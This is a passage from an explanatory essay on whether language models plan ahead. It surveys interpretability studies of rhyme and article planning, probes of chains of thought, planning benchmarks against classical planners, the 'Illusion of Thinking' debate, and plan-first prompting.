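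The planned word also influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" alone, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", replacing "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal, with wording that suits "habit". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, because the representation of the planned word caused the model to write both that word and a suitable lead-up to it.

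The study by Lindsey and colleagues is good evidence that a model trained to write one token at a time can plan a line towards its last word, but it can't establish how common such planning is. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the copy used to study it may have lacked the right features. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present.

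### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, developed a simpler test that other researchers can repeat. They applied it to 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To make a model switch from one rhyme to another, they did the following:

1. They collected 85 opening lines that ended in one sound, such as "sick", and 85 that ended in another, such as "pain".
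2. They averaged the model's activations at the end of the lines in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and multiplied the result by 1.5.
3. They gave the model a new line ending in the first sound, added this vector at a single token, and let the model write the second line as usual.

After a line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured an ending about "enduring every trick". When steered towards a different rhyme sound, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". With steering, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without it. Only the models that were worst at rhyming, including the smallest Gemma 3 model before instruction tuning, produced it much less often. When the steering vector was built from sparse-autoencoder features, Gemma 2 9B switched from rhymes for "weep" to rhymes for "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts on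 one line.

To test whether the rest of the line had changed to suit the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, nothing in the prompt showed that the word should rhyme, or with what. Every model still produced a word with the intended sound more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have favored that sound. Steered lines favored the new sound about as strongly as ordinary lines favored theirs.

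The researchers also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, separate units within an attention layer, that carry information from the end of the first line to the second. In four couplets, giving only these heads the activations they would have had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's choice between the two endings. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mattered only at certain points, usually near the end.

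Steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme even if the model had not chosen one in advance. The vector comes from lines with different endings, so adding it at "brick" may simply make the model treat the line as though it ended in "pain" and rhyme with that instead. Steering at the line break is better evidence of planning, since a line break has no sound. But that had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, while steering at the last word worked in every model. Most of the models may therefore keep retrieving the sound they have to match from the first line. The test with the missing first line still shows that they use this sound before they reach the end of the second line.

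Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on questions with one-word answers, pairing nouns that take "a" with nouns that take "an", such as "heart" and "eye". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question changed how often the model gave each noun and which article it wrote first. However, when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it much less often than a question about that noun would have.

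Another example is harder to explain as a change in how the model read the prompt. Asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, Gemma 3 27B normally writes "are" and then "3". Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected a representation of the number as well as the choice of verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question, though. Across the test questions, it changed the number in fewer than one in ten answers.

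### A planned sound or a planned word

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about small models. They tested five Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about the accountant, which require a choice between "a" and "an". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models often worked out the right number and still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

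In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made the model less likely to write "an". Strengthening them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the vector for "an" and so directly raises the probability of "an". They strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. The "accountant" features must therefore work largely through other features, including some that promote "an".

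The same models showed much less planning when writing couplets. Given 985 opening lines, the larger models rhymed more than half the time. They kept track of the required sound and of when the line was about to end, and they often identified a rhyme in advance. But Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that a planned word shaped the words leading up to it. In prose, they did find some of this influence when they steered the models towards a chosen word, and it increased with model size.

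This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen 3 and report backward planning in models as small as one billion parameters. But in their main rhyme experiment they steered models towards a sound, which any of dozens of words could satisfy, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make models choose between "light" and "night", steering changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The smaller open models therefore seem to plan mostly for a sound, and planning for a particular word may appear only in larger models, as Maar and colleagues suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and the largest open model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well plan more than the models tested here.

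*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that a model can contain information about later text without using it. In three model families, probes got better at reading this information at the line break as the models grew. The study then used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another, to test where the information affected the output. Strong probe results at the line break did not reliably mean that the information had an effect there, which depended on the model's architecture and size.

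### Looking for the answer in a chain of thought

To rhyme or choose the right article, a model has to prepare for only one upcoming word. Most problems that people would say require a plan involve several steps, and the evidence suggests that models do not plan those steps in advance.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues at Tencent trained probes on models' activations while the models wrote a chain of thought. Their method, called Tele-Lens, uses the activations at a single token to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning. They applied it to 12 tasks, using Qwen 3 32B and a smaller Qwen 2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

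The clearest result is for parity, where the model must determine whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Both models went through the list digit by digit in writing. The table shows the average probability the probe gave the correct answer, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Two digits left to count | One digit left | All digits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
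| Qwen 3 32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the running count was already in the text, and the last digit was in the prompt. The model needed only one more check to get the answer, but the probe found no sign that it had made that check early. The result was similar when the models had to determine whether two nodes belonged to the same ring of links. The probe could detect the answer only once the written path had reached the other node or returned to its start.

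On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues think this reflects a rough impression of the answer, because the early predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers when it had to respond without reasoning. When an early prediction had very high confidence, they let Qwen 3 32B skip its chain of thought. It did so on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of a broad set of exam questions, but never on parity. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

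The other two measurements also suggest a short horizon. For the model trained on the tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally fell for later tokens, but it stayed higher on tasks such as parity, where the written steps follow a fixed pattern.

The total length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but the length of a parity solution is roughly proportional to the length of the list in the prompt, so a probe could predict it well even if the model had no plan. The probe did poorly on the task with rings of links, where the length depends on the path and not on the size of the input.

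These results are good evidence that the models had not computed the answer in advance. They are weaker evidence about whether the models had planned a method. A person who decides to count the digits one by one has a plan, even though they don't know the answer until the end. The answer is easy to probe for because it is a single token, but a model could represent the next step of its method without representing the answer.

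### Paths that the model does not write

Ordinary probes have another weakness. If the probe is powerful enough, it may learn to solve part of the task itself, and its success will then reveal little about the model. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a probe to predict the answer. They used a separate network to compress large blocks of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the codes for two blocks A and B:

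I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))], over all pairs of codes a and b.

This measure is zero if codes A and B are independent and grows as one becomes more useful for predicting the other. A summarised everything the model computed while it processed the prompt, and B summarised its state just before it generated a later token.

How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. In small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, mutual information with later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a graph, it remained high for later nodes. On short paths, the computation on the prompt contained more information about the second node after the start than about the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

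Each graph had two correct paths and one false path, with no shared nodes along the way. When a model had found one correct path, the researchers checked whether its activations also held information about the other. The activations' mutual information with the unused correct path was 7.6 times as high as with the false path when paths were short, and 1.45 times as high when they were longer. With training on several future tokens, the ratios were 6.3 and 1.8, and the study found no consistent difference between the two training objectives.

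This suggests that the models considered more than the path they wrote, at least on easy graphs. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning. It shows only that the two sets of activations vary together. A model that traced every link back from the goal would find both correct paths, and information about the unused one could remain in its activations without affecting its choice.

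### Why the findings differ

The results on rhymes and parity are compatible because the two tasks require different kinds of computation. To aim for "rabbit", a model needs a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits a line about a carrot. Both clues are in the first line, so the model can combine them before choosing any word of the second, and later positions only need to use the result. When a model counts digits in writing, each count depends on the one before it. A transformer could in principle count all the digits at once, but Xu and colleagues found that their models did little better than chance on parity without a chain of thought.

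Models can carry out some dependent steps in a single forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues found two such steps when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its activations first represented Texas and then the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". On path-star graphs, where models have no familiar facts to rely on, the strongest models managed five to seven links. Distance in tokens is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead a model can plan. A rhyme ten tokens away may take one or two steps to find, while a long calculation takes many steps even if the model has to write the answer next.

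Another difference is whether the next token depends on the later one. A model can't choose reliably between "a" and "an" without some information about the noun. But a model that reasons in writing can begin with "First, let's count" whatever the answer is, so it doesn't need to work out the answer yet. This may be why Qwen 3 32B did better on knowledge questions when it had to answer at once than the probe did at the start of the model's reasoning. The model could compute more in its activations than it did when it had room to write. A failed probe can therefore mean that the model didn't need the information yet, that the probe couldn't read it, or that the model couldn't compute it.

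A successful probe can be just as hard to interpret. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied models that fix software over dozens of steps of reasoning, editing and testing. A simple probe could tell from a model's activations whether the current code would pass its tests. At best, it ranked a randomly chosen working version above a randomly chosen broken one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83), compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes predicted the outcome of edits the agent hadn't made yet, and did better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance.

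The twenty-five-step figure and the much shorter horizon that Xu and colleagues found measure different things. Each step of a coding agent can contain a long stretch of written reasoning, so the activations may reflect a plan that the agent has already written down. The probes also predict whether an edit will succeed, which is much less specific than predicting what the edit will be. If a model represents a bug as easy, or its own progress as good, a probe could reasonably use that to predict success many steps later, even if the model hadn't worked out any of the edits.

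Silva and colleagues found that the probes also worked on a second set of programming problems without retraining, so they weren't detecting only peculiarities of the first set. But the probes could also have transferred if they were detecting how difficult a problem was rather than a plan for solving it. To show that the agent was planning, researchers would need to change the activations that predict a failed edit and find that the agent then wrote a different edit, just as Claude wrote a different line in the rhyme studies when researchers suppressed "rabbit".

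## Planning benchmarks of deployed models

Planning benchmarks test how well a deployed model plans when it can reason in writing before it answers. The model gets a problem and returns a complete plan, which a program checks. Early results led many researchers to conclude that language models can't plan. The best models now compete with classical planners, but it is less clear what their scores imply about next-token generation.

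### A small Blocksworld problem

The best-known test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand has four actions: it can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack a block on another, or unstack it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives the main restrictions, which are that the hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it. This plan works:

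1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The best first move depends on what has to happen later. B and C are both free at the start, so the hand can stack B on C immediately and achieve half of the goal in two moves. But this buries A under both of them, and the hand then has to take the tower apart again.

To check a plan, a program carries out the actions one by one from the initial state. Before each action, it tests whether that action's conditions hold, then updates the positions of the blocks. At the end, it compares the result with the goal. If a model left out step 2, the program would reject the plan at the step for picking up B, because the hand would still be holding C. Most of these benchmarks accept any valid plan, not only the shortest.

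Every move in Blocksworld can be undone, so a bad start never makes the goal unreachable. A model can avoid most of the lookahead by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. It then mainly has to keep track of where the blocks are. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

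### Why researchers scramble the names

Blocksworld is decades old, so a model may have seen many solved examples in its training data. Researchers therefore also test models on Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with misleading words. In a prompt reproduced in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the four actions are Attack, Feast, Succumb and Overcome. Attack means picking up a block. A model can attack an object only if "province" (nothing is on top of the block), "planet" (the block is on the table) and "harmony" (the hand is empty) are true. Afterwards those three are false and "pain" (the hand is holding the block) is true.

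The new names make no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the conditions and effects of each action. If a model scores lower with the new names, the familiar words must have been helping it. That help does not have to come from memorised solutions, since a person would also find provinces and pain harder to keep track of than blocks.

Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, so its odd vocabulary may also have entered training data. Some later tests replace every name with a random string.

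### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

*PlanBench* (2022) turned problems like these into a standard benchmark for language models, and GPT-4 did poorly on most of its Blocksworld tests. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) compared later models on 600 of the Blocksworld problems, which had three to five blocks and needed plans of 2 to 16 steps. Kambhampati, who makes the constant-time argument discussed earlier, co-wrote the paper. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved without an example in the prompt.

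| System | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others under both sets of names. Its drop from 97.8% with ordinary names to 37.3% with random strings shows that it still depended heavily on familiar words. It took 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names and 111 seconds with random strings, while Fast Downward took about a tenth of a second on a personal computer. A hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and 65 cents with GPT-4o.

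o1-preview also struggled with longer problems. On its first attempt, it solved only 24% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues then connected it to a checker that reported what was wrong with each failed plan and let o1-preview try again. The combined system solved 98% of the problems within seven rounds.

o1-preview was also bad at recognising when no plan existed. The researchers made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory requirement to the goal. With ordinary names, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. With random strings as names, it also wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

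### Trips and calendars

TravelPlanner tests everyday planning, which rarely comes with a formal list of actions. A model receives information about flights, accommodation and restaurants and has to write a three- to seven-day itinerary that meets a traveller's requests. Early choices can also matter in this task, since an expensive hotel on the first night may leave too little money for the last.

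Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview produced correct itineraries for 10% of 180 test problems. The previous record for a model answering directly was 4.4%, set by GPT-4 Turbo. With feedback from a checker and up to ten attempts, o1-preview reached 65%.

Scores on another benchmark, Natural Plan, vary widely by type of task. The smaller o1-mini solved 94% of the calendar problems, but o1-preview solved only 4% of the trip-planning problems with ten cities. Valmeekam and colleagues regard both benchmarks as tests of scheduling more than planning, because the model mostly has to choose items that fit a set of constraints. All these scores are for 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

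### Frontier models against classical planners

By 2025, problems with five blocks were too easy to separate the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 newly generated problems from eight domains of an international planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model got one attempt and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

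The comparison, since updated with models from 2026, gives these numbers of solved problems:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

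Gemini 3.1 Pro was compared with two strong planners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each of which won a track of the 2023 competition. It did better than Scorpion Maidu when the problems used ordinary names, and nearly as well when they used random strings. The general claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for problems of this kind.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead came mostly from two domains with repetitive solutions. It solved 21 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack (making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies) and 15 more in Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts). In such domains, a model may find a general method and apply it repeatedly, whereas a planner has to search through the possible actions. Scorpion Maidu solved 15 more problems than Gemini in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up the work, and 7 more in Sokoban. In Blocksworld,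 Gemini often used the simple strategy of putting all the blocks on the table first.

Because Gemini's chain of thought was visible, Corrêa and colleagues could check whether the model recognised the scrambled problems. It consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never identified the other four. With scrambling, it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four domains, which suggests that its success with random strings didn't depend on recognising familiar problems. It used many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled problems, however, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536.

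The models also wrote several plans of more than 200 steps without a mistake. GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a problem about moving passengers by elevator. These plans are further evidence that accumulating errors don't have to ruin a long output.

Classical planners still have advantages. They typically solve a problem in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. They can also guarantee that a plan is valid, and some can guarantee that it is the shortest. The comparison accepted plans of any length, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners remain well ahead when the plan must be as short as possible.

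Success on formally described problems doesn't carry over to every kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial relations such as order, enclosure and knots, and scores reasoning and planning separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19% on the reasoning tasks and only 4% on the planning tasks. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had a proportionally much smaller drop, from 60% to 50%.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

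GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a chain of thought. A better test runs the same model with and without one. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) did this with 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. The puzzles require satisfying constraints rather than planning actions, but they resemble the 4×4 Sudoku used earlier as an example of lookahead. The model had to return a complete list of moves in one reply.

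Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the puzzles. Its score rose at every higher setting:

| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved in one reply (%) | 0.3 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 20.7 | 27.0 |

The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.3% to 27.3% when Waugh turned on its extended thinking. Nearly everything these two models could do on the puzzles therefore depended on writing out their reasoning first. Lookahead can't explain the whole difference, since a chain of thought also helps with other kinds of computation. The models could also make their moves in any order, so they could sometimes avoid guessing by starting with a cell that had only one possible value.

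Waugh also let models make moves one at a time, check the board for broken rules and start again. On 30 of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking went from solving none to 30%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning still solved none, but at its highest reasoning setting it went from 20% to 56% on a shared set of puzzles. Checking the board therefore helped even when a model already reasoned at length, much as similar checks had helped o1-preview with long Blocksworld plans.

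It is hard to draw conclusions about next-token generation from a benchmark score, because the score depends on the model's training, how much reasoning it can write, any tools or checkers, the number of attempts and the answer format. GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all generate text one token at a time, but they solved 0, 20 and 205 of the same planning problems, respectively. Next-token generation alone therefore can't explain the older models' failures. GPT-5's success also doesn't show that it looks further ahead in a single forward pass, since it could work through alternatives in writing.

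Isolating the effect of the format would require comparing models that had the same training and computation but differed in whether they could revise their output. The comparison with small diffusion models discussed earlier came closer, but the training objective also differed.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger while keeping the rules the same:

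- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
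- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model that shares its design. They tested each model 25 times at each puzzle size, using a simulator to check every move. The standard models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost completely.

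Two further results made the paper controversial. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping also didn't help, even though they then only had to carry out the steps.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that it was meant as satire. Some of its objections were still sound. The most serious was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted it as a failure when models didn't solve them.

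Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short because of real or perceived limits on output. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the models could have recalled the program, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But the result does show that a model that lists the moves incorrectly may still know the method.

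Output limits can't explain most of the collapse, though. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi take about 2,550 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came after about 40 or 50 moves. They also removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but the models still mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

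Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It did worse when two copies took turns, and the copies often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

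Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with two-person boats, where the models Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed at three pairs. The hardest solvable cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

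Tower of Hanoi requires very little lookahead once a model knows the method, because a simple rule determines each move. Failing at it is mainly a failure of execution, which also fits the finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. And the collapse may be less sudden than it looks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks. If it made independent mistakes at a constant rate, that would mean about one mistake every 150 moves, and its success rate at other sizes would be:

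| Disks | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves required | 31 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Expected success | 81% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

A small, steady error rate can therefore produce a near-collapse. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models also wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles and sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. But errors in execution are easier to fix than a lack of foresight. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without error.

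### Does step-by-step reasoning act greedily?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, make a more general argument. They treat a reasoning agent as one that gives every available action a score and takes the action with the highest score:

chosen action = the action a that maximises u(s, a),

where s is the current situation and u is the score. They call this a step-wise greedy policy, and they prove that it can fail arbitrarily badly.

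To prove this, suppose the agent scores action a at 0.9 and action b at 0.8. We can construct a situation where a leads to a dead end and b leads to a reward of any size. The agent picks a because it scores higher, and earns nothing. Beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring partial plans, can fail in the same way if enough dead ends score highly. An agent that simulates even one step beyond each action would avoid the simplest of these dead ends.

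The argument's weakness is that it places no requirements on the scores. An agent that has already worked out the consequences of its actions could include them in the scores, and choosing the highest score would then be farsighted. In the path-star graph with start 7 and goal 8, a model that has traced the path back from 8 will give node 9 the highest score and should choose it. An agent can also use a chain of thought to compare several futures before it acts. The proof shows that an agent needs information about the future, but it doesn't show that language models lack it.

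In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to answer questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They altered some problems to include first steps that looked good but led to poor results. They compared four methods, including their own, FLARE, which simulates several routes up to three steps ahead and has a language model rank them. FLARE uses the rankings to choose the next action, then plans again after taking it.

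| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Accuracy on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the correct first step, and all of them failed when forced to start with the trap. As in the path-star experiments, the hard part was choosing the first step.

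However, these tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which aren't reasoning models. In another experiment, on a text-based simulation of household tasks called ALFWorld, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The results show that standard models plan poorly when prompted to reason one step at a time, and that both explicit search and training on outcomes can improve planning.

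### A proof that took eleven days

Current agents have completed projects far longer than any task in these benchmarks. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the software that coordinated the work, the proof took 11 days and required 29,500 intermediate theorems. It runs to 13 million lines of code.

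The software, Prove2Me, stored the mathematical statements in a tree and tracked which theorems depended on which others. Agents could work on separate parts at the same time and reuse results that others had proved. Anthropic says the overall plan closely followed Wiles's original proof, and that the agents used a general-purpose research model that produced about six billion output tokens. That is roughly 200,000 tokens per intermediate theorem. Even at 20 tokens per line, the finished proof would make up less than 5% of the total, so most of what the agents wrote didn't end up in it.

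This result is hard to reconcile with any claim that systems built on next-token generation can't sustain long projects. Lean rejected invalid steps, so the agents could try again, and a mistake in one proof couldn't spread unnoticed to theorems that relied on it. By contrast, a model that writes out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves in one go fails if a single move is wrong.

The project is weaker evidence that the agents can devise a long plan themselves, because Wiles's proof already supplied the main argument. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task said that the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The agents still had to break the argument down into thousands of smaller statements and prove each one. But a single successful run can't show how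 much the plan, Lean's checks and the number of attempts each contributed.

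## Prompting experiments: asking for a plan before the answer

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a plan, a checker and a great many attempts, so it is hard to tell how much the plan helped. Prompting experiments can come closer to testing a plan on its own. Researchers give a model the same problems with two prompts, only one of which asks for an outline before the solution. The model's weights stay the same, so a difference in accuracy must come from the wording of the prompt or from what the model writes in response.

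### One problem solved three ways

Wang and Zhang (2026) use a competition problem as an example in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y, each between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

A model that answers directly has to write 117 as soon as it has read the question.

With a chain of thought, the model can start calculating. It might treat the equation as a quadratic in x and apply the quadratic formula, which gives x = (y ± 17y)/24, so x is either 3y/4 or −2y/3. In the first case, y must be a multiple of 4, which leaves 51 pairs. In the second, y must be a multiple of 3, which leaves 67. Both sets include the pair (0, 0), so the total is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

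With plan-first prompting, the model might begin with this outline:

1. Factor the left-hand side into two simpler expressions.
2. Count the pairs that make each expression zero.
3. Add the two counts and subtract any pair counted twice.

It would then write (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0, count 51 and 67 pairs, and reach 117 as before.

Both methods work, so the choice matters only if the model is more likely to make a mistake with one than the other. In Wang and Zhang's example, a solver that had planned to use the quadratic formula got 84. So a plan can commit a model to the riskier method as easily as to the safer one.

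### What a plan could change

When a model writes an outline first, it chooses an approach before working out the details. A model that starts a chain of thought by writing out the quadratic formula is already committed to that method, and a dead end may not become apparent until much later. An outline reaches the final step within a few dozen tokens, so a dead end can become apparent before the model has calculated anything.

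The outline also stays in the context, so the model can still attend to the line about pairs counted twice while it counts pairs for the second factor. This should help most in long solutions, where a model might otherwise leave out a step.

Each token of the outline also adds a forward pass, but a few lines add little computation, and extra tokens without content didn't help in the original chain-of-thought experiments. They helped somewhat in *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), where a diffusion model did the solving. A real plan added 11.3 percentage points, and random tokens in its place added 2.6.

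Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, write the probability of a solution as a sum over possible plans:

P(solution | problem) = Σ P(solution | plan, problem) × P(plan | problem).

Suppose a model chooses a good approach 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If it succeeds in 80% of cases with the good approach and 10% with the bad one, its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. Writing the approach down first raises this rate only if it makes the good approach more likely or easier to carry out. If asking for a plan raised the chance of a good approach to 80%, the success rate would rise to 66%.

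Jiang and colleagues simplify the sum by using only the model's most probable plan. In this example, that would be the good approach, and the model would succeed 80% of the time. But on a problem where the bad approach is more probable, the model would always use it and succeed only 10% of the time.

### Plan-and-Solve

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known form of plan-first prompting in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*. At the time, the usual way to get a chain of thought without worked examples was to add "Let's think step by step" after the question. They replaced this with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, also told the model to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to calculation and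 common sense.

They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics problems, two of common-sense questions and two of symbol puzzles. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems it solved. The last column shows the results for chain-of-thought prompting with handwritten examples.

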